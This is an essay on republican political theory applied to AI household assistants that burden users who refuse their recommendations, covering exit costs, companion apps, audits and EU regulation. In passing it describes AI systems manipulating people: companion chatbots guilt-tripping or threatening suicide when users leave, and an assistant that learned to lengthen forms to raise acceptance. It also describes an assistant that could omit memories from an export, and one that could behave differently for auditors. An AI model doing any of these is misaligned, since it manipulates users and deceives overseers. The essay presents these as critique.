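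Version E involves no manipulation, since nobody created the delay to influence anyone. An assistant that learned to lengthen the forms without instruction is a harder case. The provider did not intend that influence at first, so it was not manipulating Ben under Susser and colleagues' definition. But once its staff discover what the software is doing and decide to keep it for the commission, they intend the influence as much as if they had designed the software to have it.

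### Steering people towards their own goals

Steering is easiest to defend when it is open and serves the user's own goals. Suppose Ben has told the assistant that he wants to save money and eat less salt. In an improved version B, the provider earns no commission, adds forms only when a choice conflicts with one of those goals, and explains why at the top of each form. A year later, Ben has lower blood pressure and more savings, and is glad of both.

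Many objections to steering don't apply here. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards ends they chose, because it damages the process of deciding. They imagine someone who is pleased that a lifelong bad habit has suddenly disappeared but confused about why. Ben isn't confused in this way, because the forms state their purpose.

But when Ben told the provider what he wanted, he didn't give it permission to make him fill in forms. A woman who tells her neighbour that she wants to get fit hasn't asked him to hide her car keys. A person can value making a decision as well as getting a good result. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

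Being right about what is good for someone also doesn't give anyone authority over them. Wall notes that many people think a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment, even if the treatment would clearly be best for the patient. The doctor has no right to proceed, although the doctor's knowledge gives the patient a reason to listen. If this is true when a life is at stake, knowing more than Ben about salt hardly gives the provider a right to delay his crisps.

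For many household decisions, there may be no single right answer for the provider to know. Wall borrows Robert Nozick's idea that no ranking of the goods in a life is uniquely correct, and that people express their individuality partly in how they combine those goods. Doctors can tell Ben what salt does to his blood pressure, but not how much a slightly lower reading is worth compared with a packet of crisps while watching the football. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned" it is.

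The provider can still recommend, explain and warn, and it can turn version B into version A by asking Ben whether he would like a delay. If he says yes, he has authorized the same forms, provided he keeps the kind of control Andrea had over her drinks cupboard. If he says no, the provider has learned that he doesn't want this kind of help.

One objection is that the people who most need a delay will refuse it or never answer. This is partly true, though the provider could reduce the problem by asking on a quiet morning instead of at midnight. It could also turn the delay on for everyone and let each user turn it off with one tap. But many people keep the default, so leaving the delay on would be poor evidence that they had authorized it.

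Another objection is that this argument exaggerates the importance of a few minutes' delay. Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit can sometimes outweigh the harm of manipulation, as when manipulation is the only way to save a life, and a single open delay does much less harm than manipulation. But the assistant deals with ten decisions every day. Jeremy Waldron, whom Susser and colleagues quote, asks what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate "so many" of their choices for their own good. Open forms are milder than the influences he has in mind, but his point about frequency applies to them too.

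### Whether added effort makes people think

The provider in version B also says it wants people to think before they refuse. Researchers have begun to test similar ideas about what effort does. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. Each participant wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one alone, and one with each of six chatbots designed to be harder to use. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt each paragraph was their own, and later took two memory tests.

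| What made the chatbot harder to use | Gain in sense of ownership | Recall of what they wrote | Recognition of their own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replied only with questions | 2.25 | Better | Better |
| It required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long | 1.92 | Better | No clear change |
| It replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Better | Better |
| It showed replies for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Better | No clear change |
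| It asked users to draft an answer before it replied | 1.04 | No clear change | No clear change |
| It showed replies only while users held down four keys | 1.00 | Better | No clear change |

The baseline is the ordinary chatbot, where the average ownership rating was 2. All six designs increased people's workload and the time they took. A paragraph took just over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word requirement roughly doubled that. On average, all six designs also took longer than writing without any AI.

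A greater sense of ownership did not always mean that the chatbot had helped people think. Some participants felt the paragraph was theirs because the chatbot had become so inconvenient that they stopped using it. "I just wrote it myself," said one participant with the 15-second limit. Another found that losing sight of the reply distracted them from developing their ideas.

The same obstacle could also help one person and hinder another. One participant liked the chatbot that only asked questions because it suggested directions for thought. Another, who had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence for it, found the questions frustrating. Some people worked around the obstacles, for example by adding strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words. Chen and Gero conclude that effort is useful when it goes into the task and obstructive when it goes into satisfying the constraint.

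The assistant's forms require both kinds of effort. Asking Ben why he prefers another plumber might help him think about his reasons. Making him retype his address and confirm twice is more like making him hold down four keys. A provider that only wanted him to reflect could keep the question and delete the rest, which might cut the time from six minutes to 20 seconds.

A provider in version B that wanted people to think would also have at least as much reason to question acceptances as refusals. In Chen and Gero's study, the effort fell on people who used what the AI produced, whereas the assistant's forms fall on people who reject it. *When History Overrides Intent* mentions research on "cognitive forcing functions", which are also meant to interrupt easy acceptance. They reduce overreliance by prompting people to examine an AI system's advice.

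The evidence is limited, since the study involved 24 people, sessions of about an hour and paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. It did not test consumer choices, such as picking a plumber or an electricity tariff. Participants' suggestions may apply more widely. When the researchers asked them to design a chatbot, many wanted one that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help, or obstacles they could turn on and off. ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025 to guide people through problems step by step, already gives users that choice.

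Clara might turn on a similar feature that occasionally asked her why she was accepting a recommendation. The six-minute forms wouldn't make her think, because she never refuses one.

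## What it costs to leave the provider

A user who resents the assistant's forms can stop using it. Republicans care how hard that is, because a provider has less power over people who can easily go elsewhere. An exit cost is what a person loses or must do to stop using a provider. In Lovett's theory, people depend on a relationship to the extent that their exit costs are high, and this dependence is part of what makes domination possible. People can be dependent even if they are able to leave, as long as the exit costs are more than anyone could reasonably expect them to bear.

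### Markets as protection

Republicans have never agreed about markets. In *Republicanism and Markets*, Taylor contrasts Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who admired the ancient Romans' contempt for commerce, with Adam Smith, who praised commerce. Smith pointed out that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one.

In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), the political theorist Robert Taylor sides with Smith. One of his examples is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. Workers with no other possible employer have to accept low pay, and perhaps unsafe conditions or a ban on lunch breaks. If many employers compete for workers who can change jobs at no cost, a firm that treats them badly loses them. Pettit agrees that in a well-functioning labour market no one "would be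 at the mercy of a master".

Taylor relies on Pettit's earlier definition of domination as the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will. Under perfect competition, a firm can't set its terms at will, because supply and demand determine them. It can't depart from those terms with impunity either, because its customers or workers would leave. The provider in version D could still add the forms to its software, but it might lose all its users within a day if they could switch to an identical assistant in one tap.

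Free exit also changes how we should judge discretion. Taylor compares taking a job under a manager with ordering omakase, a meal that the chef chooses, at a sushi restaurant. The diner isn't under the chef's arbitrary power if they expect to enjoy the surprise, have plenty of other places to eat, and can trust the chef to stay within understood limits, such as not serving a burrito. Letting an assistant choose the week's groceries could be just as harmless. But switching assistants may be harder than switching restaurants, because an assistant may hold a year of someone's preferences and have access to their accounts.

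Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) extends the argument to Pettit's drinks cupboard example, in which Bob holds Andrea's keys and she controls him by telling him when to return them. Taylor imagines a market of people who offer to hold keys at various prices and levels of quality. Customers could replace a careless keyholder, so they would hardly need to give instructions.

The cupboard is an awkward example for him, though. If Andrea could change keyholders instantly, she could dismiss Bob on Tuesday night and hire someone who would hand over the keys at once. The delay in version A has the same weakness if the user can switch assistants at 11pm and order a pizza. People who want to bind themselves need leaving to take at least as long as the craving lasts. A day's notice would be enough for the pizza, and would give the provider little power over anyone.

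### What Ben would have to replace

Suppose Ben has used an assistant for a year and wants to move to a rival. The old assistant has a record of which boiler he has, which foods he dislikes and when he is at home, and the new one has none of this. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 young people who had relationships with AI companions, shows that having to repeat oneself can put people off. One man wanted to talk to his companion about an argument with his mother, but the software kept losing track of earlier conversations. He decided not to bring it up because he would have had to "explain everything again". He hadn't changed provider, but anyone who does so without transferring their data also has to repeat themselves.

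Ben must also reconnect his bank, his electricity supplier and the shops he uses. The table shows one way the time he needs to leave might add up to ten hours.

| What Ben has to do | Hours | Would a copy of his data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the new assistant about his home, diet and habits | 4 | Yes |
| Reconnect his accounts | 3 | No, because he has to authorize each connection |
| Compare rivals and learn to use the new one | 2 | No |
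| Check that regular orders and appointments have moved | 1 | Slightly |

Ben faces these burdens only once. Others last as long as he stays away, particularly if he goes back to managing without an assistant. If he has forgotten how to compare electricity tariffs, and plumbers have stopped answering their phones because bookings now arrive through assistants, each decision might take him nine minutes instead of the original six. All ten would then take an hour and a half a day.

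Ben can recover his own skills with practice, but he can't make plumbers answer their phones again. Those alternatives declined because thousands of people stopped using them, and they would recover only if thousands went back. Neither the users nor the provider need have intended this, although the provider benefits.

### How much a provider can get away with

We can estimate how much effort a provider can impose before leaving becomes worthwhile. Let c be the hours of extra effort it imposes on a user each month, and T the number of months the user looks ahead. Let E be the one-off exit cost in hours. Finally, let d be the monthly shortfall of the next-best service, meaning how many more hours a month it would take than the present assistant would without the imposed effort. Leaving pays only if

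c × T > E + d × T.

Dividing both sides by T shows that the provider can impose up to E/T + d hours a month without giving the user a reason to leave. The table gives this limit for a user who looks 12 months ahead. The last column gives the limit per refusal, assuming Ben keeps refusing twice a day, or about 61 times a month.

| Ben's alternative | E (hours) | d (hours a month) | Most the provider can impose in a month | For each refusal |
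|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly worse rival that is hard to move to | 10 | 0.5 | 1.33 hours | 79 seconds |
| The same rival, but easy to move to | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 hours | 35 seconds |
| The same rival, with no cost of moving | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 hours | 30 seconds |
| An equally good rival, with no cost of moving | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| No rival, so every decision takes six minutes again | 0 | 30.4 | 30.4 hours | 30 minutes |

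If leaving took Ben one hour instead of ten, the provider could impose less than half as much effort on him. Removing the last hour would make little further difference, because Ben would still lose half an hour a month with the rival. Making it easier to leave therefore reduces the provider's power but doesn't end it. The power disappears in the fourth row, Taylor's perfect market, which requires an equally good rival as well as a move that takes no time.

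The last row shows how much users' protection depends on having a rival assistant. Leaving itself takes Ben no time, but the provider could make each refusal take half an hour before he would be better off without the assistant. With a 12-month horizon, one extra hour a month in d gives the provider as much room to burden refusals as 12 extra hours in E. If a regulator made switching easier while rival assistants closed down, users could end up less protected than before.

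For a republican, the limit also roughly measures how far the provider can interfere with impunity. If the limit is 30 seconds per refusal, the provider's power might fall under Pettit's allowance for trivial penalties. That would be harder to argue if the limit were 30 minutes.

By this calculation, Ben should already have left the provider in version C. Its forms take 73 hours of his year, whereas switching to the slightly worse rival would take 16, including the ten-hour move. But if he looks only one month ahead, staying takes about six hours and leaving takes ten and a half, so he stays. If he repeats the comparison each month, he gets the same answer, and he could lose 73 hours a year this way without making an arithmetical mistake. Looking two months ahead would change his mind.

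The formula also assumes that Ben is paying attention. Many of the Google users in the search engine experiment weren't, so the provider's real limit is probably higher. A user also has to know about a cost to leave because of it. Ben can time how long a form takes, but if the assistant recommends more expensive plumbers in return for a commission, he may never work out how much extra he is paying.

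A provider can raise the limit as well as take advantage of it. Each hour Ben spends teaching the assistant his preferences makes it more useful and harder to replace. If this adds an hour a month to the time he would lose by leaving, E grows from one hour to 13 over a year, and the provider's limit rises from 0.58 hours a month to 1.58. The provider could therefore leave its users alone while they settle in and add the forms later. Investors in digital platforms often accept this sequence and don't expect a company to make much money until it is dominant.

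### When users become attached

Leaving a provider can bring grief, which is hard to measure in hours. This is unlikely with a grocery assistant, but many users of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, become attached to them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with such chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also kept a diary for the study and shared excerpts from their chats in it. Six of the relationships had ended.

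One woman decided to delete her chatbot app after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but she said the chatbot's farewell "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep it. Another user wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because its animated characters seemed so lifelike. When another woman tried to end her relationship with a chatbot, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the message frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

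Attachment can also earn the provider money directly. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and she had to win him back. Reconciling took many more messages than usual, so she used up her free daily allowance and had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that the apps are designed to hold onto their users. The excerpts show what the chatbots wrote, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies intended. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill character in a book. On Pettit's view, a company that never meant its chatbots to write such messages would not have interfered deliberately, though it might if it learned of them and let them continue. The sample is also small, and a few participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, so we can't infer from it how common these experiences are.

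In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. More than a third drew an emotionally manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. The researchers then tried similar replies on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats and found that they increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment.

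These experiments measured how long people took to leave a conversation, which is different from leaving a provider. Manipulative farewells may delay the first but encourage the second, since they also made people more inclined to give up the app. That inclination would protect users if they acted on it, but users who felt guilty or curious might still stay longer in each conversation.

Attachment clearly doesn't keep everyone from leaving, and many people do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app with many different chatbot characters, and later heard back from 439 of them. About a quarter of those (108) no longer used chatbots at all. The researchers lost touch with the other 743, so the true share could be quite different.

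*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Banks on 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app whose developer shut it down. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. This suggests that they were more attached to the character than to the company, so being able to take the character elsewhere might have made losing the provider much easier. The paper also describes a study in which people felt less loss when they had notice that an immersive AI interaction was going to end than when it stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached.

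### Cancelling, exporting and moving memory

Lawmakers have regulated cancelling a subscription more directly than any other part of leaving. In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements would have taken effect, because the commission had skipped a required preliminary analysis. A narrower law from 2010 requires companies that charge customers repeatedly online to give them a simple way to stop the charges. The commission can also pursue individual companies, as it did in 2019 when it sued Match Group, which runs dating services. Chen and Hiniker note that a permanent order now requires Match Group to simplify cancellation.

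Since July 2022, Germany has required websites to offer a cancellation button for most ongoing consumer contracts. EU law has also required an online button for withdrawing from a contract since June 2026, but the right to withdraw usually lasts only 14 days, too short to help someone who objects to forms a provider adds in the second year.

These rules would do little for Ben. His assistant is free and funded by commissions, so he has no subscription to cancel. He stays because of the ten hours of work, and the relevant law for that concerns data portability, people's ability to take their data to another service.

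Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a format that other software can read, and to ask the company to send it straight to a competitor where that is technically feasible. European regulators interpret this to include data from observing someone's behaviour, such as past orders, but not what the company has inferred from it. Ben could take his shopping history with him, but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that he will pay more for good bread, which may be what made the assistant convenient. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required more from companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including continuous access to the data, but only for the services that the Commission has named.

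Providers have also built some tools for moving user data themselves. In April 2023, OpenAI added an export feature for ChatGPT conversations. In October 2025, when Anthropic extended Claude's memory feature to individual paying subscribers, it let them import memories from rival chatbots and export Claude's. To import memories, the user asks the old chatbot to write out its stored memories and pastes the answer into Claude.

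This takes minutes, but it relies on the old chatbot to give a complete answer. A provider that wanted to keep Ben could have its assistant leave out the boiler and the bread, and he might not notice until something went wrong. A legally required export in a format that outsiders can check would be safer.

Even a perfect export would only remove the four hours Ben spends explaining himself. Leaving would then take him six hours instead of ten, and the most time the provider could impose on him would fall from 1.33 hours a month to one. Three of those six hours go to reconnecting accounts, which is slow partly for good reason, since a bank shouldn't let new software spend Ben's money without asking him.

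### Leaving one provider for another

Radical republicans, who think that domination can be structural, object that leaving is an individual remedy for a structural problem. The formula supports their objection, because if every provider adds the same forms, the rival's shortfall, d, is as large as the imposed effort, c, and users gain nothing by leaving, however easy it is to leave.

They also doubt that people will leave when they can. Digital platforms can get users so used to an arrangement that it seems natural, just as people learn to click "accept" to get on with what they were doing. Someone who has stopped noticing the forms won't look for an assistant without them.

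Another part of the objection is that people may still have to deal with a company after they stop being its customers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on infrastructure from Google and Apple. Similarly, if Ben's clinic and town council ran their bookings through the assistant's provider, he would still have to deal with that provider after deleting the app.

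One reply is that Taylor expects the state to create competition, rather than workers resigning one at a time. He wants it to break up cartels, tell people about other jobs and perhaps pay for them to move to where the work is. For assistants, the state could similarly act against providers that agreed on their forms, and make switching easier for everyone. This would help if the providers had colluded, but it would help less if each had added forms independently because commissions were the only way to fund a free product.

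According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans like Pettit also have a standard answer, which is that agents dominate people through systems, rather than systems dominating people through agents. Even if that is right, Ben still has nowhere better to go, which was the radicals' point.

Another argument for exit is that people who leave can protect those who stay, but this depends on the provider having to give everyone the same forms. Such a provider may keep its forms short to avoid losing the users most likely to leave, which also benefits inattentive users. A provider that can personalize its forms doesn't face this constraint. Taylor describes how an employer without competitors might pay less to groups of workers who are unlikely to leave, identified by race, gender or age. An assistant has much better information about who is likely to leave. It could shorten the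 forms for anyone who asks to export their data, and lengthen them for users who have linked many accounts and never looked at a rival.

Leaving can also weaken the people who remain. Taylor generally prefers exit to complaint, its main alternative, partly because a state strong enough to supervise every workplace might itself dominate people. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, criticizes the idea that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Drawing on Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argues that people who can't easily leave may organize and speak up together. Suppose 500 of the provider's 100,000 users care enough to campaign against the forms. If they can switch in a minute, they may leave instead, and the other 99,500 lose the people most likely to have complained on their behalf.

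This is a reason to let users complain as well as leave, but it does little to justify making leaving difficult. A provider could hardly defend Ben's ten hours of work by saying that the work might turn him into a campaigner. *'I'm Outta Here'* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that low exit costs can be essential protection against depending on another's arbitrary will, but that they serve the wider ideal of non-domination only under certain conditions.

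One such condition is surely that the person leaving can do without whatever else is tied to the provider. If a landlord installs the assistant in a block of flats and takes repair requests only through it, a tenant could export every memory in seconds and still have to move house to avoid its forms.

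## Design and governance that would prevent domination

A tenant who can get away from the assistant only by moving house needs protection that doesn't depend on leaving. Hamilton, drawing on Pettit, says a society can shield the weak from the resources of the strong, regulate how the strong use those resources, or give the weak resources of their own. For the household assistant, it is more useful to sort remedies by how they affect the provider's power to add the six-minute forms. A remedy can remove that power, put it under users' control, or leave it with the provider but discourage its use.

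If Ben runs the assistant on his own computer and the provider can't alter it, the provider no longer has the power to delay him. If the provider can delay him only when he asks, and has to stop when he says so, it still has that power but he controls it. A fine discourages the provider from adding the forms, but it can still add them whenever it is willing to pay.

Only removing the power or putting it under users' control fully meets the republican standard, because discouragement leaves an uncontrolled power in place. Strong discouragement can come close, since a provider that would certainly lose its business for adding forms can hardly add them at will. But Ben would then depend on whoever imposes the penalty, and if a regulator can ignore forms when it has other priorities, he has to hope that it keeps acting on them. A right to compensation that he can enforce in court protects him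 better.

### Changes to the assistant

The table shows how four changes to the assistant would affect versions B to E.

| Change | Effect on the provider's power | B (for the user's good) | C (for profit) | D (unused power) | E (always slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user can set delays | Puts it under the user's control | The delay stays only if the user wants it | The forms go | The provider can't add forms | No change |
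| Refusing takes no more effort than accepting | Limits it, if someone enforces the rule | The forms go | The forms go | Adding forms would break the rule | Accepting might have to become slower |
| The assistant keeps a readable record of every added cost and the reason for it | Discourages its use | The user learns the reason | The user learns about the commission | There is nothing to record | The user learns that the provider added nothing |
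| The user runs the model | Removes it | The user can delete the forms | The user can delete the forms | The provider can't add forms | Other choices stay slow unless the model can speed them up |

If only Ben could set the delays, he might choose none for plumbers and a day's notice for late-night pizza. Schmidt calls such arrangements "choices over choices" and thinks they give people more direct control than a vote or a complaint could. The provider must be unable to overwrite the settings. Apple's "Ask App Not to Track" option, which Hamilton mentions, works roughly this way. The user makes the choice, and the phone's operating system withholds the advertising identifier from the app. A phone could hold Ben's delay settings too. Its manufacturer would then have some power over him, but little reason to slow his search for a plumber unless it sold its own assistant.

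A provider could get around the setting by calling its questions "safety checks" or letting some pages load slowly. The limit therefore has to cover all the time the provider adds, whatever the provider calls it. It should also start at zero, since many people never change a default.

Few companies will voluntarily offer such settings if doing so loses them money. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), a republican paper on social media algorithms, describes a 2014 experiment in which Facebook let users turn off its ranking algorithm and see posts in order of date. They spent less time on the site, posted less and logged in less often, which threatened advertising revenue. This suggests why a company that earns money from engagement would not offer such a control. It doesn't show whether those users were better off, since some may have found the site duller.

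A rule requiring equal effort is easier to check, because anyone can count taps. However, refusing a plumber in one tap may leave Ben with a leaking pipe and nobody coming to fix it, so the rule would have to cover every step up to booking a different plumber. Even then, the provider could hide the other plumbers' prices or take an hour to confirm a booking with any of them. It could also comply by adding six minutes of forms to its own recommendation, which would help nobody.

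The record would address users' ignorance of why they are delayed. Hamilton wants users to be able to view an explanation of each recommendation and easily override it. The assistant could explain its delays in the same way. Ben might read in an entry that his form took 8 minutes and 10 seconds, that the answers the plumber needed took 90 seconds, and that the provider added the other 6 minutes and 40 seconds in March to reduce refusals. He would then know that he was in version C, not version E, which he can't tell from the form itself.

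A provider that wanted to hide its motive could write "to improve service quality" in every entry. If the assistant had learned on its own to lengthen forms, there might be no human reason to record. The provider could still state what it had trained the assistant to maximize and how acceptance changed with form length. Ben is unlikely to read 3,650 entries a year, so the record would be more useful if he could pass it in a standard format to a consumer group that could compare it with thousands of others.

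If Ben ran the model himself, the provider could not impose updates on him. Developers already release some AI models for people to download, and Seth Lazar mentions locally run systems as a reason not to equate algorithmic intermediaries with online platforms. Such an assistant could also help Ben in version E, and with other companies' forms, by filling in the forms for him. A booking site might respond by blocking automated visitors, so other people would still have power over Ben, though the developer would not.

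A downloaded model may keep a preference that its developer trained into it, such as a habit of praising one electricity company. The developer can't strengthen that preference later, but Ben may never notice the preference. He also needs suitable hardware and has to keep the software secure. If he lets the developer install every update automatically, the developer regains the power to change the model. Most people would probably pay someone else to run the model, and would then need protection from whoever runs it.

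### Audits and a duty of loyalty

An auditor with access to the provider's records could compare the forms given to frequent refusers with those given to everyone else, without recruiting volunteers. The auditor could also order an experiment that users can't run themselves, letting a random group of them refuse with one tap for a month, and then publish the acceptance rates of that group and the rest. In version D, which has no forms to time, the auditor could check who at the company can add them and whether anyone else has to approve.

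Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An assistant could similarly shorten its forms for any account that seemed to belong to an auditor, so the timings need to come from ordinary users. Comparing times would also miss a provider that kept its forms short but asked embarrassing questions.

It matters who decides how much effort is reasonable. Maas points out that the EU's AI Act leaves many details to technical standards, which are written by private bodies that often rely on people from the industry. Maas doubts that these people have the expertise or the legitimacy to turn human rights into technical requirements. If providers' staff wrote the standard for household assistants, they might well accept six minutes as reasonable.

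A legal duty of loyalty would regulate the provider's reasons instead of its forms. Lawyers and trustees already have to act in their clients' interests and avoid conflicts with their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data, calling these companies "information fiduciaries". A provider with such a duty could hardly defend version C, where it wastes Ben's time to earn a commission.

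Version B is harder for this approach because a provider that sincerely believed its groceries were better for Ben might argue that loyalty required it to delay his crisps. The duty would have to include following his instructions, as a lawyer must generally follow a client's decision on whether to settle a case. Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticized Balkin's proposal because company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. A court could put users first, but it would have to find out why the provider designed a form as it did, and few companies would put an intention to discourage refusals in writing once they could be sued for it.

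A duty of loyalty gives Ben some control over the provider if he can bring the case himself, but it works more like a fine if only a regulator can enforce it.

### Votes that bind the provider

Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés argue in a joint chapter that consulting users, a popular answer to complaints about AI companies, does little about domination as long as it is voluntary for developers. Developers can still decide whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop asking. Maas compares this to living under a benevolent dictator.

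*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) describes a poll that Elon Musk ran on Twitter in December 2022, less than two months after buying the company. He asked users whether he should step down as its head and promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, 57.5% of them for him to go, and he handed over to a new chief executive the following year. The users got what they voted for, but nothing had obliged Musk to ask them, and he still owned the company.

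Maas wants participation in AI design to be enforceable. The AI Act mentions involving outside stakeholders, but qualifiers such as "when relevant" leave the decision to the company. Maas proposes that the law require an independent person, trained in including those affected, to join the design process and advise on whom to involve. Developers would have to disclose what people told them and show how they used it. Participants could contest the result, and someone independent would check it.

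This would make it much harder to ignore users, but a provider could listen carefully to Ben, document his objections and still keep the forms. Maas accepts that real control would sometimes include the power to stop a system from being developed. The equivalent for the assistant would be a binding vote on whether the provider may add delays.

Voting on AI design takes time and money, and may produce worse decisions. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that calls for participation don't justify these drawbacks, because AI systems by themselves create no new coercion. Maas replies that people can't opt out of AI in areas such as medicine and finance, so they are subject to it whether or not they agree. That reply is persuasive about hospitals and banks, but less so about a grocery-ordering app, which people can more easily avoid.

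A vote also gives each person very little control. If 100,000 other users voted at random, Ben's vote would break a tie about once in 400 votes. If they leaned even 51 to 49 one way, his vote would almost never change the result. Pettit would say this much control is enough if people share it equally, and it may be the best anyone can get for rules that must be the same for everyone, such as which companies may pay commissions. But Ben's forms don't have to be the same length as Anna's, so there is no reason to let other users outvote him on that.

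### Owning the assistant

Users could go further and own the provider. Maas discusses Trebor Scholz's idea of platform cooperatives, which workers or users own and run together, and James Muldoon's proposal to own digital services at the smallest workable level, whether local, regional, national or global. Hoeksema sorts republican remedies for digital power into competitive markets, democratic alternatives to existing services, and democratic control over the market. A cooperative assistant would be a democratic alternative, and users of commercial assistants might benefit from being able to switch to it.

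Some members of a cooperative might have reason to waste other members' time, even though they seem to have no reason to waste their own. Suppose 60,000 members agree with every recommendation and 40,000 are like Ben, who accepts three more recommendations a day when refusing requires a form. If the cooperative earns 50 cents per acceptance, the forms bring in an extra $60,000 a day, or 60 cents for each member if they share it equally. Every member would receive $219 a year. Ben would spend 73 hours a year filling in forms, while the 60,000 would never see one, and they have enough votes to introduce the forms.

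So even a cooperative needs a rule that protects each member's choices from the majority. If it rented its AI model from another company, it would also depend on that company.

If a town council or a national government owned the assistant, its users could vote out the people in charge, but they would also be voting on everything else those people did. They would also give the state detailed information about their diet, their finances and when they are at home. Maas warns that a remedy for corporate power could create domination by the state, and suggests exploring "associative democracy", which leaves more decisions to citizens' own associations.

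### Public steering against private steering

Schmidt takes on the worry about the state more directly. Critics of nudging fear that it gives governments an uncontrolled power over citizens. He argues that it can do the opposite:

1. Private companies already steer people on purpose, usually in ways that are neither transparent nor under those people's control.
2. Public bodies can steer people openly and under democratic control.
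3. They can use this power to contain private steering.
4. So public steering can reduce the uncontrolled power that people live under.

He describes several ways to do this. Governments can replace a company's steering with their own, as they do when they require plain packaging for cigarettes. They can regulate it, for instance by making internet companies start with stricter privacy settings. They can leave it in place and counteract it, as Britain does with traffic-light labels on sugary food in healthy-looking packets. Or they can threaten to regulate. In the assistant's case, a public body might replace the provider's ranking of electricity tariffs, limit the forms, require the words "we earn a commission if you accept" at the top of each form, or warn that it will act if the forms get any longer.

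Schmidt argues that a company that loses customers rarely learns why and may respond with more aggressive marketing, which weakens the market argument that customers can already punish a company by leaving. Effective steering also increases sales, so the market can reward it. In version C, for example, the forms that annoy Ben also raise the provider's income from him.

The danger is that the regulator will itself dominate people. Schmidt's answer relies on Pettit's conditions for democratic control: people must have influence over what the government does, that influence must push policy in a direction they want, and they must share it equally. Schmidt adds that public bodies can often run nudges locally, for instance in schools or hospitals, where student representatives or patient organizations can help control the nudges.

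This is a good answer to the claim that public steering must dominate people, but a weaker defence of actual governments, since many fall well short of Pettit's conditions. A regulator that can only shorten forms is also much less dangerous than one that can add new ones. If a health ministry took over the provider's software to delay orders for crisps, Ben would be back in version B with a more powerful provider. Containment is therefore safest when it removes obstacles a company has created or adds information, and riskier when officials choose what people buy.

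### Providers that operate across borders

A government can control only the providers within its reach. Jamie Susskind's *The Digital Republic* (2022), which Hamilton discusses, proposes that algorithms should be technically sound and consistent with the democratically determined moral standards of the community that uses them. Susskind focuses on national regulation and accepts that different rules in different countries would burden international companies.

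Hamilton criticizes Susskind for treating the survival of the democratic state as the basic goal, whereas Pettit values democracy because it protects people from domination. Hamilton also argues that a community's moral standards may themselves violate some members' freedom. A town that strongly disapproved of salt could approve version B by a large majority, and Ben would still have to fill in a form to order crisps.

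Hamilton's other criticism is that national regulation gives international companies too much freedom. During the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, the military used Facebook to incite hatred, and the victims had no authority over the executives in another country who decided what the platform would allow. Hamilton also thinks technology companies change their products faster than legislatures can respond. He therefore calls for supranational institutions like the EU, which can regulate companies that a single state can't.

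An assistant's provider could threaten to withdraw from a small country that banned its forms, but it would be much less willing to leave the whole EU. However, a supranational regulator is further from the people it protects, so they find it harder to control. Ben could more easily influence a national consumer authority, especially if that authority could pass his complaint to a body powerful enough to act on it.

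### The law in December 2026

The law most relevant to the forms would be the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

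The wording about distorting behaviour could cover forms that deceive nobody. If the provider's own figures showed that the forms raised acceptance from 50% to 80%, it would be hard to call the distortion immaterial. The proposal also lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives as one example a false claim that a product has almost sold out, which works by deception rather than added effort.

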